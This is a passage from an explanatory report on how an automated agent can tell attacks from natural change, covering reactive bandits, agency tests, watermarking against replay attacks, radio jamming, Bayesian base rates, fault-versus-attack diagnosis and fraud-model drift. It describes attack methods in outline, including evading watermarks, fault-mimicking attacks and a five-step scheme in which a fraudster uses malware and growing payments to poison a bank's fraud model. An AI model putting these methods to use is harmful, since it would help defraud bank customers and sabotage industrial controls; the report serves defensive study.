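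*Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015) had already shown how an agent can learn the bandit's attitude, β, while it plays. The agent draws a value of β from its current beliefs, plays the best response to that value, and updates its beliefs. On a poster, Ortega and colleagues report that the agent learned the true value very quickly. UCB1, a standard algorithm for bandits that do not react, never settled on the best mix of arms. Other bandit algorithms switch to a defensive strategy when rewards stop looking random, but they do not estimate how hostile the bandit is or allow for a friendly one.

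### Testing whether something is pursuing a goal

A payoff that falls when the agent becomes predictable is evidence of a reaction, but it does not show what is reacting. Research on agency offers ways to test whether something in the environment is pursuing a goal.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition under the name "functional agency", because the definition concerns what a system does, not what, if anything, it experiences.

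Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. It gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it heads right and 30 per cent if it heads left. An experimenter can change these conditions and give the mouse time to learn. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse will start heading left. It will also head left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. But if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it will stop responding to changes in the ice. This shows that position was only a means to the cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the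 test, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

The payment agent could run a similar experiment on its steel supplier by announcing that it will now pay for the weight on the manufacturer's scale instead of the weight on the invoice. A supplier who was deliberately sending too little steel would no longer profit from it, so the gap between the two weights should close. If the manufacturer's scale is at fault, the gap should remain, but the manufacturer would then pay an honest supplier for half a kilogram too little on every delivery during the experiment. The result could also mislead, because an honest supplier might respond to the announcement by checking its own scale and fixing a fault there, which would also close the gap.

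The test only works if the system can notice the experiment and adapt to it. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Likewise, an attack program that follows fixed instructions would fail the test, even though the person who wrote it would pass.

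Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can also mistake an agent's actions for chance when the agent benefits only through its policy's effect on someone else's decisions. Extortion seems to fit, because carrying out the threat earns the extortionist nothing and the money comes from the victim's decision to pay.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test that requires no experiment. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device follows rules that link what it senses to what it does, whereas an agent pursues a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

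P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is the same average over all the rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to one that it was a device. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps came out as a device with 92 per cent probability. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards a different one. It looked like a device until they allowed for agents that change their goals, and then it was clearly an agent. An adversary who behaves randomly, or who wants something missing from the list of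 goals, could therefore pass for a device.

Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The method also has little evidence to use when the system makes only one simple choice, as the writer of a single email does. More generally, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system can be described as acting on some set of goals and beliefs, although the description may be trivial. A test for agency therefore has to measure how well such a description works compared with the alternatives. There is also little evidence from realistic settings. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested only small grids. Their own attempt to train a classifier for goal-directedness,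 on toy decision problems and a small language model, gave preliminary results.

Evidence that something has a goal does not show that it is hostile. Kenton and colleagues' first example of an agent is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm would change its price if its customers became more sensitive to price, but it need not wish them harm.

### Secret noise in the control signal

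Engineers already use probes to protect industrial plants from replay attacks. In a replay attack, an attacker records a sensor's readings while the plant is running normally, then plays them back while damaging the plant. Once a plant has settled into steady operation, the replayed readings are statistically identical to true ones, according to *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (Ahmed et al., 2022). The attacker doesn't need to understand how the plant works. The Stuxnet worm replayed recorded readings to hide its attack on a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) describes one version of the worm that raised the pressure in the centrifuges and another that made them spin erratically.

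Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence called physical watermarking. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and keeps them secret. Genuine sensor readings should show the effects of those changes. If an attacker replays a recording of old readings instead, it shows the effects of earlier changes, which do not match the current ones.

For example, suppose a heater's controller moves the temperature up or down by 0.2 degrees at random every minute, and the readings also vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The movements are too small to see in a plot, but the controller records the direction of each one. If successive readings are independent, it takes about 150 of them on average to raise the odds of a replay twentyfold. With movements of 0.4 degrees, it takes about 35, but the watermark adds four times as much variance to the temperature.

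Faster detection therefore means worse control. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) evaluates a watermark by both its attack detection rate and the loss of performance it causes. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) look for the best compromise when the controller has to learn the plant's parameters as it runs. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) applies CUSUM, a standard change detector, to the watermark together with the gap between each reading and its forecast.

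With watermarking, sensor readings are suspicious if they do not react to the controller's commands, because a real plant has to react. This is the opposite of the bandit test, where a reaction to the agent's strategy is suspicious. A missing reaction does not prove an attack, because a jammed valve or a frozen sensor would also make the watermark disappear. A frozen sensor is easy to recognise if it repeats the same number, but readings may still vary normally when a valve is jammed.

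A watermark also fails against an attacker who can reproduce its effects by reading the commands and using a good model of the plant to calculate what the sensors should show. Rubio-Hernan et al. (2017) found that Mo and colleagues' scheme works only against some attacks, and described two kinds of adversary who can evade it. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss watermarking alongside another approach, in which the defender keeps changing how the system behaves so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

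### Changing policy to expose a jammer

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a probe to distinguish directly between an attack and a natural change. They simulate a radio that chooses one of 16 channels in each time slot. Only two channels work at any moment, and the working pair changes in a regular order. Once the learning agent that controls the radio has discovered this order, it picks a working channel about 95 per cent of the time. A jammer, also a learning agent, learns the radio's habits and then blocks one channel per slot, which cuts an undefended radio's success rate to an average of 14 per cent.

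A sudden drop in success could also mean that the channels have started to follow a different order. To find out, the radio keeps two spare policies trained in advance. Both find working channels, but they have almost no channel-to-channel moves in common. One tends to move between neighbouring channels, and the other usually skips them. When the success rate drops, the radio loads one of the spare policies. It then checks the rate every 2,000 slots and switches to the other if the rate is below a threshold such as 40 per cent.

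A jammer that has learned one pattern of moves has to adapt each time the radio switches policies, and the success rate under attack rose to about 52 per cent. Wang and colleagues then removed the jammer and shuffled the order of the channels. The success rate fell almost to zero because both spare policies relied on the old order. They conclude that there is a jammer if the spare policies restore some of the success, and that the environment has changed if they do not.

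If the radio concludes that its environment has changed, it retrains. If it concludes that there is a jammer, it trains a model to imitate the jammer, uses the model to predict which channel will be blocked, and often chooses another. Against the jammer, this defence brought the success rate back to about 90 per cent. It also reached about 90 per cent after the shuffle, although more slowly than a radio with no defence. The defence is therefore a reasonable response to either cause, but it is useless as a probe because the result is much the same in both cases.

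Probing with the spare policies lowers the radio's success rate even when there is no jammer, from the usual 95 per cent to 80.5 or 71.5 per cent, depending on the policy. In the team's demonstration, the radio used them for 8,000 slots before it confirmed the attack and switched to the better defence. It lost up to about 3,000 successful transmissions during that delay because its success rate was 52 per cent instead of 90.

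The evidence for the rule is also thin. Wang and colleagues tested only one kind of jammer and one kind of natural change, and do not report how often the diagnosis is wrong. A complete shuffle is an easy case because it ruins both spare policies at once. The radio would wrongly diagnose a jammer if a faulty transmitter interfered only with its usual sequence of channels, because a spare policy would restore its success. It would wrongly diagnose a changed environment if a more powerful jammer blocked every channel, since neither spare policy would help.

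### Attackers who do not react, or who wait

The powerful jammer would escape detection because it does not need to respond to the radio. Researchers in online learning call an adversary oblivious if it fixes its attack in advance. *Chasing Ghosts* (2014), a paper on learning from a sequence of rewards, treats this as a special case of a reactive adversary, whose rewards depend on the player's current action and last few actions. In Ortega and Legg's model, an oblivious attacker has a β of zero, as chance does. The harm comes from its habit, Q. The gap between coin flips and predictable play cannot be used to tell who chose that habit or why.

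The forged notice of new bank details may well be an attack of this kind. If a fraudster sends the same email to ten thousand firms, changing the payment agent's routine won't affect what arrives. A fixed attack has the same weakness as Wiener's Augustinian devil, because a defence that works against it will keep working. But the manufacturer could still lose £48,000 to the first email.

The agent can still probe such an attack if it knows how a genuine sender should react. For example, it might reply with a question about the last delivery of bearings. A mass email will not produce an answer, just as a recording will not reflect a new watermark. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox might find the answer there, so a phone call to a number already on file is a better probe.

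Other attackers do react, but not while the agent is testing them. Wang and colleagues' jammer starts in a listening mode, in which it studies the radio without blocking anything. It returns to this mode when the radio begins to adapt, so that the radio will go back to its earlier behavior. The attacker in Rani and Franceschetti's model also starts by observing, and a probe during that time would detect no reaction.

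A patient foe could defeat the bandit test in the same way. Suppose it has a β of −2 but imitates an indifferent bandit for the 1,000 rounds of the test. The agent concludes that it can safely stay with arm 2, which should win 60 per cent of the time. The foe then returns to its usual behaviour, which cuts the win rate to 17 per cent. Ortega and Legg acknowledge that learning an environment's attitude from past rounds requires extra assumptions, such as that the attitude stays the same, and a patient foe deliberately breaks that assumption.

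The agent can make waiting less attractive to an attacker by continuing to probe at unpredictable times. Each probe must offer enough to tempt the attacker, because a fraudster waiting for £48,000 will handle a £1 test payment honestly. But a probe with higher stakes also does more damage if the attacker exploits it.

### Reactions without malice

Many environments react to an agent even when nobody is trying to harm it. *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) models a website that chooses which ads to show. Each ad has some chance of attracting a click and also affects how willing the user is to click on later ads. If users tire of repetition, a site that always shows its most popular ad will get fewer clicks over time. These users look adversarial under the bandit test, because the site gets fewer clicks when its choices are predictable.

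The mutual information test can be wrong in the same way. Given the ad on the screen, the site's strategy still helps predict whether the user will click, even though no one has spied on the site, because the strategy also determined which ads the user saw before. The test was designed for a one-round game. Over many rounds, the agent has to compare cases in which both its past actions and its current action were the same.

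Markets are harder to classify because they contain people with goals. Suppose the manufacturer's agent buys steel every Monday, and the price on Mondays begins to rise. Its own orders may be pushing up the price, as any large order can. Other traders may also have noticed the pattern and started buying on Friday to resell on Monday. To separate these explanations, the agent could choose some of its buying days at random and compare prices just before it orders. If the price is already higher on the regular Mondays than on comparable random days, someone is probably anticipating its orders. But such traders are only trying to make a profit, and would treat any other predictable buyer the same way.

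The agent doesn't need to know the traders' motives to choose when to buy. If predictable orders are expensive, it should vary its buying days, whether the cause is a rival who wants to hurt the manufacturer or a trader who has never heard of it. Motive matters more for other decisions, such as whether to drop a supplier or report a crime. A reaction alone is weak evidence of motive, so for these decisions the agent also has to consider how common attackers are and who stands to gain.

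## Weighing the evidence: base rates, likelihoods and who gains

How the environment reacts to the agent is one clue to the cause of a change. The agent usually has others already, such as the address an email came from, the week a problem began, or who profits from the change. It can use Bayes' rule to combine these clues with the base rate, which is how common attacks are among the changes it meets.

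### The odds that a notice is forged

The rule is simplest when written in odds:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the evidence if the change is an attack, divided by its probability if the change is natural. The notice of new bank details can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 such notices are forged, so the odds of forgery start at 5 to 995. The agent then sees that the email came from a look-alike domain, which differs from the supplier's by a letter or two. Suppose this is true of 60 per cent of forged notices and 0.1 per cent of genuine ones, because a few firms own two similar domains. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.001, or 600, which raises the odds of forgery to about 3 to 1, a probability of about 75 per cent.

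Counting notices gives the same answer. Of 1,000 notices, 5 are forgeries, and 3 of those come from a look-alike domain. Of the 995 genuine notices, about 1 also comes from such a domain. So about three out of four notices from a look-alike domain are forgeries. The clue is very strong, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that the notice is genuine, because genuine notices are so much more common.

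The agent can take further clues into account by multiplying the odds by each clue's likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of forged notices and 10 per cent of genuine ones asked for payment the same day, a ratio of 6, which would raise the odds from 3 to 1 to 18 to 1. But the agent may multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent once the cause is known. Perhaps the honest firms with two similar addresses are mostly in the middle of a merger, and half of them also ask for payment the same day. The ratio for the second clue is then only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which raises the odds to just 3.6 to 1.

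A strange event is evidence of an attack only if it is more likely under attack than in normal operation. If the new account number ends in 777, the chance of that ending is one in 1,000 whether the notice is genuine or forged, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Some strange events are evidence against an attack. It would be very unusual in normal operation for the warehouse scale to suddenly read zero for every delivery, but a supplier who was quietly sending too little steel would be even less likely to cause it. Anomaly detectors that learn only from normal data measure how improbable an observation is when nothing is wrong, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable it is under attack.

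### When a phone call is worth its cost

Suppose a call to the supplier costs £20 in staff time and a successful fraud costs £50,000, slightly more than the invoice because it includes dealing with the aftermath. If a call always exposes a forgery, the call is worth making whenever the probability of fraud is above 20/50,000, or 0.04 per cent.

Every notice passes that test. Even when the email comes from the supplier's correct address, the probability of fraud falls only to about 0.2 per cent, because 40 per cent of forgers use that address or appear to. Skipping the call would then cost an average of £100 to save £20. The agent should therefore call whether or not the email comes from a look-alike domain. The domain could still affect whether it takes more drastic steps, such as freezing all payments to the supplier.

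The manufacturer is unlikely to know that exactly 5 notices in 1,000 are forgeries, but it can decide without an exact figure. With these costs, it should call about every notice if more than about 1 in 1,000 is a forgery. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, it should call only about the notices from look-alike domains, which would still have a nearly 6 per cent probability of being fraudulent.

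### Four clues about the missing steel

The agent can use other kinds of evidence to explain the short deliveries of steel. The cause may be a fault in the manufacturer's scale, a fault in the supplier's scale, or cheating. Suppose that for every gap caused by cheating, 60 are caused by the manufacturer's scale and 40 by the supplier's. The agent then notices four things, and the table gives invented probabilities for each.

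| Clue | Manufacturer's scale at fault | Supplier's scale at fault | Supplier cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap favours the supplier | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Other suppliers' deliveries show no gap | 2% | 95% | 95% |
| It began the week the warehouse stopped its spot checks | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| It is largest for the most expensive of four grades of steel | 25% | 25% | 75% |

If the clues are independent, the agent can multiply the probabilities in each column, then multiply the results by 60, 40 and 1. This gives 0.003, 0.095 and 0.1425, so the probability of cheating is 0.1425/0.2405, or about 59 per cent. An agent that left out the supplier's scale would have put it at 98 per cent. "Chance" covers several possible causes, and evidence that rules out one of them may be only weak evidence against another.

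Gaining from a change is weak evidence of having caused it. A faulty scale has to favour one side or the other, so a gap in the supplier's favour only doubles the odds of cheating. The evidence is even weaker when almost any change would benefit someone. A rise in the price of steel, for example, benefits everyone who sells it. And if the agent only investigates gaps that cost it money, every gap it looks at will favour the supplier. The direction of the gap then carries no information, and the probability of cheating drops to 42 per cent.

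Timing has a similar weakness. A gap that began the week spot checks stopped looks suspicious, but so might one that began the week a warehouse manager left or the supplier lost a large customer. If ten weeks in the year would have looked equally suspicious, a natural fault has about a 20 per cent chance of starting in one of them, compared with 2 per cent for any single week. The agent should decide which dates matter before it looks at when the gap began.

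The manufacturer can settle part of the question by putting a certified test weight on its own scale. But no weighing can distinguish an honest fault in the supplier's scale from cheating, because the steel is missing in both cases. The manufacturer can claim the missing steel either way, and needs to decide which one happened only if it is considering a harsher response.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

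Base rates can be far lower than in the bank-details case. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined software that monitors computer activity and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. He imagined a small site where a few tens of workstations log a million records a day and two break-ins occur daily, each leaving traces in ten records. An intruder therefore accounts for 20 records in a million, or 0.002 per cent.

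If the software catches every break-in and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66 per cent of its alarms are real. If it catches 70 per cent of break-ins, the figure drops only to 58 per cent. The false alarm rate has a much larger effect. Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, so the site produces 100,000 events a day. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 then produces about 100 false alarms a day, against at most two real ones, so about 2 per cent of alarms are real.

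Axelsson argued that most people who answer a device's alarms would lose faith in it if half of them were false. He based this on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. Intruders can take advantage of this loss of faith. He mentions old security lore that the time to tamper with a building's alarm is during normal working hours, when the staff are used to hearing it go off by mistake.

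He also compared published test results with the standard he had set. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although a few came close to the standard. Those detectors date from the 1990s, and he assumed the figure of two break-ins a day. But the arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for rare attacks in a large amount of ordinary activity. An AI agent that stopped work for each false alarm would waste time and money, even though it might not grow tired of them as a person would.

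*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Axelsson's numbers show why it can help to wait for more evidence. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, one alarm raises the odds of a break-in from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50. A second, independent alarm about the same user would raise them to 20 to 1. Waiting loses this benefit if one harmless program sets off both alarms, and it gives a real intruder longer to do damage.

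The agent can also raise the base rate by sorting emails by what they ask for, before it judges whether any of them looks suspicious. Forged bank notices might be 1 in 100,000 of all the emails the manufacturer receives, but 5 in 1,000 of those that ask for a change of account. It is practical to phone about every email in that smaller group, but not about every email the manufacturer receives.

### Finding the sensor that disagrees

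In the steel example, the most useful clue about the manufacturer's scale was that other suppliers' deliveries had not changed. An agent with many sensors can make the same kind of comparison automatically. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) describes a method that predicts each sensor's readings from those of all the others and tests whether the relationship has changed. This can expose a replay attack on a single vibration sensor, because the replayed readings from yesterday will not match what the sensor beside it is measuring today.

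They tested the idea on 25 simulated sensors, with an attacker who made one sensor's readings independent of the rest. The method detected the attack and identified the right sensor 96 per cent of the time when the mutual information between that sensor and the others was 0.2, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was 0.01. A method that tested each sensor separately almost never succeeded.

Natural change was a much bigger obstacle. The team also added simulated attacks to real data on household energy use, gas sensors and deaths from Covid-19. The method detected most attacks when they shuffled the data in time, which removed any natural drift, but with the data in its original order it raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack. A version with a threshold that allowed for drift missed more than 90 per cent of attacks in all three data sets. A more flexible statistical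 model detected 63 per cent of the attacks on the energy data, but identified only 4 per cent of the affected sensors. Kulinski and colleagues conclude that without further assumptions it is "difficult (if not impossible in certain cases)" to tell a harmless shift from an adversarial one. Drift makes large departures common even without an attack, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

Knowing how the sensors are connected provides some of the missing assumptions. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of possible causes and their effects with probabilities attached. In its example, a cart that has to balance a pole estimates its position from a wheel sensor and a camera, and its speed from the wheel sensor and a motion sensor. If alarms go off for both position and speed, the simplest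 explanation is an attack on the wheel sensor, because it contributes to both estimates.

The strength of this clue depends on two error rates. Suppose that, for each quantity, the detector has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 30 per cent chance of missing an attack, roughly the figures in the experiment. If the alarms are independent, the probability that both sound is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 when someone is attacking the wheel sensor and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 when there is no attack. The likelihood ratio is nearly 200. Andersson and Dán point out that engineers can measure the false alarm rate on ordinary data, but the miss rate is harder to estimate because they rarely have representative data on attacks. Their model therefore treats the miss rate as uncertain.

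The cart stops using any sensor it classifies as under attack. In simulations, it dropped the pole much less often than carts with other defences, which all failed every time when the attacks were long. But the network has no category for broken sensors, so it could classify a worn sensor as under attack. This mistake is harmless for the next few seconds, because the cart should stop relying on a bad sensor whatever is wrong with it.

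### Telling a fault from an attack in an industrial plant

The mistake matters more when someone comes to repair the sensor. Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019), in *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that a fault and an attack can have almost the same symptoms but need different responses. A repair fixes a fault but does not help if an attacker only made a working part look broken.

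A floodgate's water-level sensor might disagree with the scale painted on the wall because the sensor is dirty or because an attacker is altering its data on the way to the control room. If cleaning the sensor corrects the reading, the cause was probably dirt. If an attacker is altering the data, a new sensor will soon seem as bad as the old one. The operator can also check whether strangers can reach the cable and when someone last serviced it. A backup sensor with the same wrong reading points towards an attack, provided that the two sensors seldom fail together. Operators may have too few records of past attacks to calculate the probabilities, in which case they have to rely on expert judgement.

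Müller, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *CyPhERS*, combine evidence from the machinery with evidence from the computer network that controls it. Their system learns what is normal from data recorded without attacks or faults, then flags unusual readings in both. A set of rules interprets the flags:

- If only physical readings are unusual, the likely cause is a physical failure.
- If only network traffic is unusual and there are signs of malice, such as messages to or from an unknown device, the likely cause is a cyberattack.
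- If only network traffic is unusual and there are no such signs, a network device has probably failed.
- If both are unusual and there are signs of malice, the likely cause is a cyberattack that is affecting the machinery.

They tried the system on recordings from a laboratory plant that pumps water between eight tanks. In one incident, one tank held too little water and another too much, while the network traffic was normal. That pattern indicated a leak between the tanks. In another, two controllers began exchanging traffic with an unknown device, and then one tank overfilled while the next ran low. An attacker had altered the water-level readings that the controllers sent each other, so a pump did not start when it should have.

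The recordings contain 20 attacks and nine faults, and Müller and colleagues report that the system's flags identified every type. They give no accuracy figures because some of the labels in the data are wrong. One label named a flow sensor that never communicates with the controller under attack, while the system flagged a different sensor that does.

The test also favoured the rules, because the attacks came from an extra computer attached to the network, which made an unknown device a reliable sign of malice. An intruder who took over a computer already on the network would not leave this sign. Someone who opened a valve by hand might leave no trace in the network, and the rules would then classify the open valve as a physical failure. The rules could also mistake a technician's new laptop for an attacker.

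With enough examples of attacks and faults, a program can learn to tell them apart. *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination*, by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Mississippi State University, explores this approach for electricity grids. Grid operators normally judge the cause of a disturbance themselves, but they are less reliable when an attacker is trying to deceive them. Müller and colleagues object that such a program needs many examples of rare events and cannot identify types of event it has never seen.

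The base rate is a further problem if attacks are more common in the training data than in a real grid. Suppose a program correctly classifies 95 per cent of attacks and 95 per cent of natural disturbances. If one real disturbance in 1,000 is an attack, only about 2 per cent of the disturbances it labels as attacks will be attacks. High accuracy on a balanced set of examples may therefore mislead an operator about how far to trust each label, though an operator who knows the real base rate can correct for this.

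### Attackers who imitate faults

All these methods rely on attacks looking different from faults, and an attacker can try to remove the difference. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, work out when this is possible for an attacker who tampers with the commands sent to a machine. They describe the machine by

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + η

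Here x is the machine's state, which might be a temperature and a pressure, u is the controller's command, and η is an unexplained push on the state. The matrix A describes how the machine behaves without commands, and B describes how commands affect it. An attacker who adds α to the command produces a push of Bα. A fault of size f produces a push of Ef, where E describes how faults affect the machine. The test estimates η and calculates

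M = (distance from η to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η to the nearest possible fault)

η looks more like a fault if M is positive and more like an attack if M is negative. In Roy and Dey's simulation, the state has two parts, which a command pushes in the ratio 3 to 2 and a fault pushes in the ratio 2 to 5. A push of (4, 10) is exactly what a fault of size 2 would produce and is 6.1 away from anything an attacker could produce, so M is 6.1. A push of (3, 2), which matches the command ratio, gives an M of about −2.0. Once its estimates had settled, the test correctly identified both simulated cases, one fault and one attack.

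The attacker in this example cannot perfectly imitate the fault, because the only available command pushes the state in the wrong direction. If the machine had a second, independent control, an attacker who could tamper with both could produce any push, including (4, 10). M would then be zero for every real fault, and the test could not tell a fault from an attack. Roy and Dey call this kind of attack fault-mimicking.

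The test also assumes that the controller can measure the whole state, that the sensor readings can be trusted, that a fault and an attack never happen together, and that engineers know in advance how faults affect the machine. It identifies only the route by which a disturbance reached the machine. A sticking valve is a natural fault, but it acts through the same route as a command, so the test would classify it as an attack. If the engineers had included sticking valves among the possible faults, the test would be inconclusive.

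Forgers of bank notices can imitate honest suppliers in a similar way. Suppose they learn to break into suppliers' real mailboxes, and use look-alike domains no more often than honest firms do. The likelihood ratio for the sender's address, which was 600, falls to 1. A notice then has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a forgery, whatever address it comes from. A £20 phone call is still worth making, because that chance is above the 0.04 per cent needed to justify the cost.

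Imitation would do more harm if checking were expensive. If each check cost £150, checking would be worth the money only if the risk of a fake notice were above 0.3 per cent. An agent still using the old figures would put the risk that a notice from the correct address was fake at 0.2 per cent and skip the check, when the real risk was 0.5 per cent. The agent's likelihood ratios have to be kept up to date, for the same reason banks have to retrain their fraud models.

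Some evidence is harder for an attacker to remove because removing it would defeat the attack's purpose. A cheating supplier can make its short deliveries look like the errors of an unreliable scale, and even send too much steel now and then, but on average it has to send too little or it gains nothing. The forger can copy the supplier's letterhead, writing style and email address, but has to give an account from which they can collect the money. If the manufacturer can find out who owns that account, it has evidence that a better imitation of the email wouldn't remove. This evidence is less useful against a saboteur who only wants to disrupt the manufacturer's payments and doesn't need to receive the money.

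## Fraud detection: when offenders cause the drift

An agent updates its likelihood ratios from recent cases, but an offender can supply some of those cases. Banks have long faced this problem, because their customers change their habits while fraudsters change their methods. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, put UK losses from payment fraud in 2024 at £1.17 billion. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that worldwide losses rose from $9.84 billion in 2011 to $32.39 billion in 2020.

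### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data that a model works on. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe each case by its features x, such as the amount and time of a payment, and its label y, such as fraudulent or genuine. Real drift changes p(y | x), the probability that a payment with given features is fraudulent. For example, if fraudsters start to favour payments of £40, a £40 payment becomes more likely to be fraudulent. Virtual drift changes only how common the features are, such as when customers make more payments at night.

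Drift also varies in speed. It is sudden if the data change overnight, and incremental if they pass through intermediate stages, as when inflation slowly raises the average payment. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate while the new one becomes more frequent, as when customers try a new payment app and then use it more often. Drift can also recur, as it does with Christmas shopping.

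The lockdowns of 2020 caused sudden natural drift. In May that year, MIT Technology Review reported that a card fraud detection company had to adjust its algorithm because so many people were buying gardening equipment and power tools. Those customers were not trying to influence the algorithm, so learning from their purchases was the right response.

### Labels that arrive late or never

A bank could see which changes matter by counting its model's mistakes, but it learns of many of them too late. Bank staff usually review only the payments that the model flags (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023, *Fraud Detection Under Siege*). A fraudulent payment that the model misses counts as genuine until someone complains, which may take weeks. Network security has a similar delay. *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of analysts who label packets as malicious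 only hours later, after investigating a run of failed transactions.

The bank therefore has to decide what to learn from a change before it knows which of the new payments were fraudulent. Suppose the number of payments of £300 to £400 to newly opened accounts doubles in a month. If a popular new marketplace caused the increase, the model should learn that these payments are normal, or it will keep blocking honest customers. But if the increase came from fraudsters whose payments passed as genuine, the same retraining will teach the model to let those payments through.

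Korycki and Krawczyk point out that attackers can use false examples to make a model adapt when nothing has really changed, or to slow its adaptation when something has. False examples that look new can also take up the time of the people who label unusual cases.

### Teaching a bank's model to accept fraud

Putting misleading examples into a model's training data is known as poisoning. An outsider can't edit a bank's records, but Paladini and colleagues describe how a fraudster could get the bank to add the examples itself:

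1. The fraudster infects a customer's device with malware and studies the usual amounts and times of the customer's payments.
2. The fraudster trains a substitute for the bank's model on data from elsewhere, drafts payments that resemble the customer's own, and lowers the amounts until the substitute accepts them.
3. The fraudster submits the payments. If the bank's model flags one, the bank freezes the account and the attack on that customer ends. If not, the bank records them as genuine.
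4. The bank retrains its model on the new records.
5. The fraudster returns with more payments and larger amounts.

The most cautious of the three simulated fraudsters raises the amount by up to 75 per cent each time, so a first theft of €400 could grow to €700, €1,225 and €2,144 over three more rounds. This can work partly because of retraining and partly because the model judges each payment against the customer's own history. Each successful theft becomes part of that history, so €700 looks less unusual after €400 has gone through.

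Paladini and colleagues tested the attack on six fraud detection systems, using real transfers from an Italian bank with mostly simulated frauds added. In each simulation, the fraudster targeted 30 customers for two months. A fraudster who knew nothing about the bank's system stole between €42,000 and €350,000 on average, depending on the system and the strategy. The systems detected at least one fraud against 54 to 91 per cent of the victims, but often after money had been stolen. A fraudster with complete knowledge of the system was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million.

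These totals include frauds the model would have missed anyway and any it missed because of what it had learned. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave similar results in most cases, which suggests plain evasion accounted for much of the loss. The clearest exception was a neural network whose attacker knew everything about it. The network's losses were €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000 to €555,000 with fortnightly retraining.

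Lunghi and colleagues doubt that poisoning card-fraud models is practical, and they consider evasion the greater danger. Banks process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to add enough to change the model. In Paladini and colleagues' simulations, a fraudster without complete knowledge added at most about 0.024 per cent of the transactions. By comparison, *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an experiment in which flipping 5 per cent of the labels, about 200 times as large a share of the data, cut a model's detection rate for insurance fraud from 88 to 47 per cent.

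But a fraudster who wants to rob 30 people can change each victim's history with a few payments, without changing how the model scores everyone. Seeing that history is harder. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) notes that the main earlier attacks on card-fraud models also assumed access to customers' past transactions. Malware could plausibly provide that access for a few dozen victims, but less easily for thousands.

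### Keeping bad lessons out

One defence is to compare training data with a small set of examples that people have checked. Paudice (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, flags training examples that lie unusually far from such a set. Testing how each example affects the model would be more direct, but would require retraining the model once per example. Paladini and colleagues object that outlier detection won't work against the fraudster they consider, whose payments closely resemble the victim's own.

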